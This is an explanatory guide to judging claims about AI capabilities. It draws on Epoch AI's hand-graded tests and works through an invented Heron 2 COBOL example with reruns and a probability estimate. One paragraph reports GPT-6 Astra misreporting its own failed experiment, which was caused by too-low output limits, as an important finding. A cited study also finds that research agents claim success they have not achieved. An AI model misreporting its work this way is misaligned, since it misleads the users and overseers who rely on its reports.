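Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* proposes a slower way to gather evidence, by testing AI on tasks that people do at work and repeating the tests as models improve. Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, tried this with tasks from his own job in February 2026, and the AI failed all of them.

Epoch then extended the idea to 11 tasks from across the organisation, including graphic design and short research articles. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) defines the score as the share of items met on a checklist that Epoch would apply to an employee's work. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with 65% each. Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of their outputs if a person had submitted it, so the scores do not mean that the models would have saved 65% of the work. Epoch had dropped one task, making a basic chart, because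 Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try.

Astra ran an experiment on other AI models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. A user who trusted its summary could have posted this false finding in good faith, with a genuine transcript attached.

Epoch repeated the test with newer models in November. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the employee standard, not even the two that led the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

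A single index can also hide differences between fields. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* breaks down Epoch's index by field for two earlier models. GPT-6 Astra was ahead of Fable 5.1 overall, 166 to 164, but behind it in software engineering, 164 to 167. Hand grading also covers qualities that automated tests tend to miss, such as whether a chart is too cluttered to read.

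Epoch's hand-graded scores aren't a general ranking, though. They reflect Epoch's own work and standards, and the test is small. If all 11 tasks in the October round had counted equally, one could have moved the average by up to nine points. Rankings also depend on which fields are tested. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and finance, despite calling it bad at software engineering. They deliberately left out government work, so a ministry would learn more from trying the models on its own files.

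| Practice | How it helps | Main weakness | How far tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring forums | Removes every planted post | Misses early reports of faults | Tested on research agents, not on human readers |
| Discounting all reports equally | Limits overconfidence | Leaves the balance of opinion unchanged | Tested in simulations where people knew the unreliable share |
| Weighting by checkable detail | Favours claims that others can test | Chatbots can invent detail | Proposal |
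| Grouping copied reports | Stops one source from counting many times | AI can reword the copies | Arithmetic established; untested on AI forums |
| Following a fixed panel | Keeps fake accounts out | Companies can favour members, who also read each other | Proposal |
| Surveying a random sample | Includes quiet users | Slow; people misjudge time saved | Well tested for opinions, unreliable for time saved |
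| Using a crowd-voted leaderboard | Hides the models' names from voters | Votes show preference and can be rigged | Attacks and one type of defence tested in simulations |
| Rerunning the claimed task | Checks the claim itself | Misses rare faults and private work | Works in practice, as with Reflection 70B |
| Grading a model on one's own work | Matches the reader's needs | Few tasks, expensive to grade | Epoch has published two rounds since October 2026 |

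### One release, from the posts to a statement

Suppose a company releases a model called Heron 2, and within three days 40 posts praise its ability to translate old business programs from COBOL, a 1950s programming language, into Java. The model and all the numbers below are invented.

The reader first restates the praise as a testable claim: given a COBOL program of up to 2,000 lines and its tests, Heron 2 writes a Java version that passes every test without human help. The reader also decides in advance to count a result as reproduced if at least five of ten attempts succeed.

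Of the 40 posts, 25 link to the same demonstration video or repeat a phrase from it. Whether they come from a campaign or from people who enjoyed the video, the reader can count them as one report. Together with the other 15 posts, that makes at most 16 independent reports. A plain average of all 40 posts would count the video 25 times, and the effective number of reports would be only 2.5 (40² ÷ (25² + 15)).

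The reader found these posts by searching for praise, so they don't show how many people tried Heron 2 and failed. A second search, for complaints, should get just as much time. A concentration test isn't worth running, since Vijeh's test found nothing even with 800 mentions.

Three of the 15 separate posts include a full transcript and the starting files. The reader runs each task ten times with the same version and settings, and checks whether the finished program works instead of relying on Heron 2's report. The subtitle of *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) gives a reason for this check, "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise". In their test, the best AI research agents achieved at most 15% of the improvement from a human-invented method.

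Heron 2 succeeds eight times on the first task, six times on the second and never on the third, so two of the three results are reproduced. The third poster may still be honest, since a model that succeeds only occasionally can easily fail ten times in a row.

A reporter could write that Heron 2 translated two published COBOL programs in most of the newspaper's own attempts and failed every time on a third. The story should give the model version and say that most of the enthusiastic posts trace back to one video. It shouldn't say that programmers are abandoning COBOL or that users in general are impressed. A reporter without time for the reruns could say only that people had posted transcripts and that nobody at the newspaper had checked them.

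**A forecaster** needs a probability, for example that Heron 2 can translate at least half of all such programs. Suppose results from earlier models suggest 30%. Popular launches attract praise whether or not the model is good, so the posts as a group might multiply the odds by only 1.2. Suppose also that a model that good would repeat a posted success 80% of the time, and a worse one 30% of the time. Two successes in three reruns then multiply the odds by about 2, and the probability rises to 51%. But people choose which successes to post, and even a weak model may repeat an easy one. If the worse model would repeat a posted success 50% of the time, the reruns barely change the odds, and the probability is only about 35%.

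The forecaster could therefore say "somewhere between 35% and 50%, and a test on fresh programs would change my mind". If the forecaster had treated the 40 posts as independent and applied the factor of 1.9 from the earlier example of 20% contamination to each one, they would have multiplied the odds by more than 100 billion.

An official considering Heron 2 for a pension system could conclude that there is good evidence it can translate some programs, but none yet on how often it would succeed with the ministry's. The next step is a trial on, say, 20 of the ministry's programs, chosen at random so that nobody picks the easy ones. Even 20 perfect translations would be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 14%, because a model that failed that often would still translate all 20 correctly 5% of the time. That failure rate is too high to justify switching off the old programs in a system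 that pays pensions, but 20 perfect translations would justify running the old and new programs side by side for a few months and comparing every payment.
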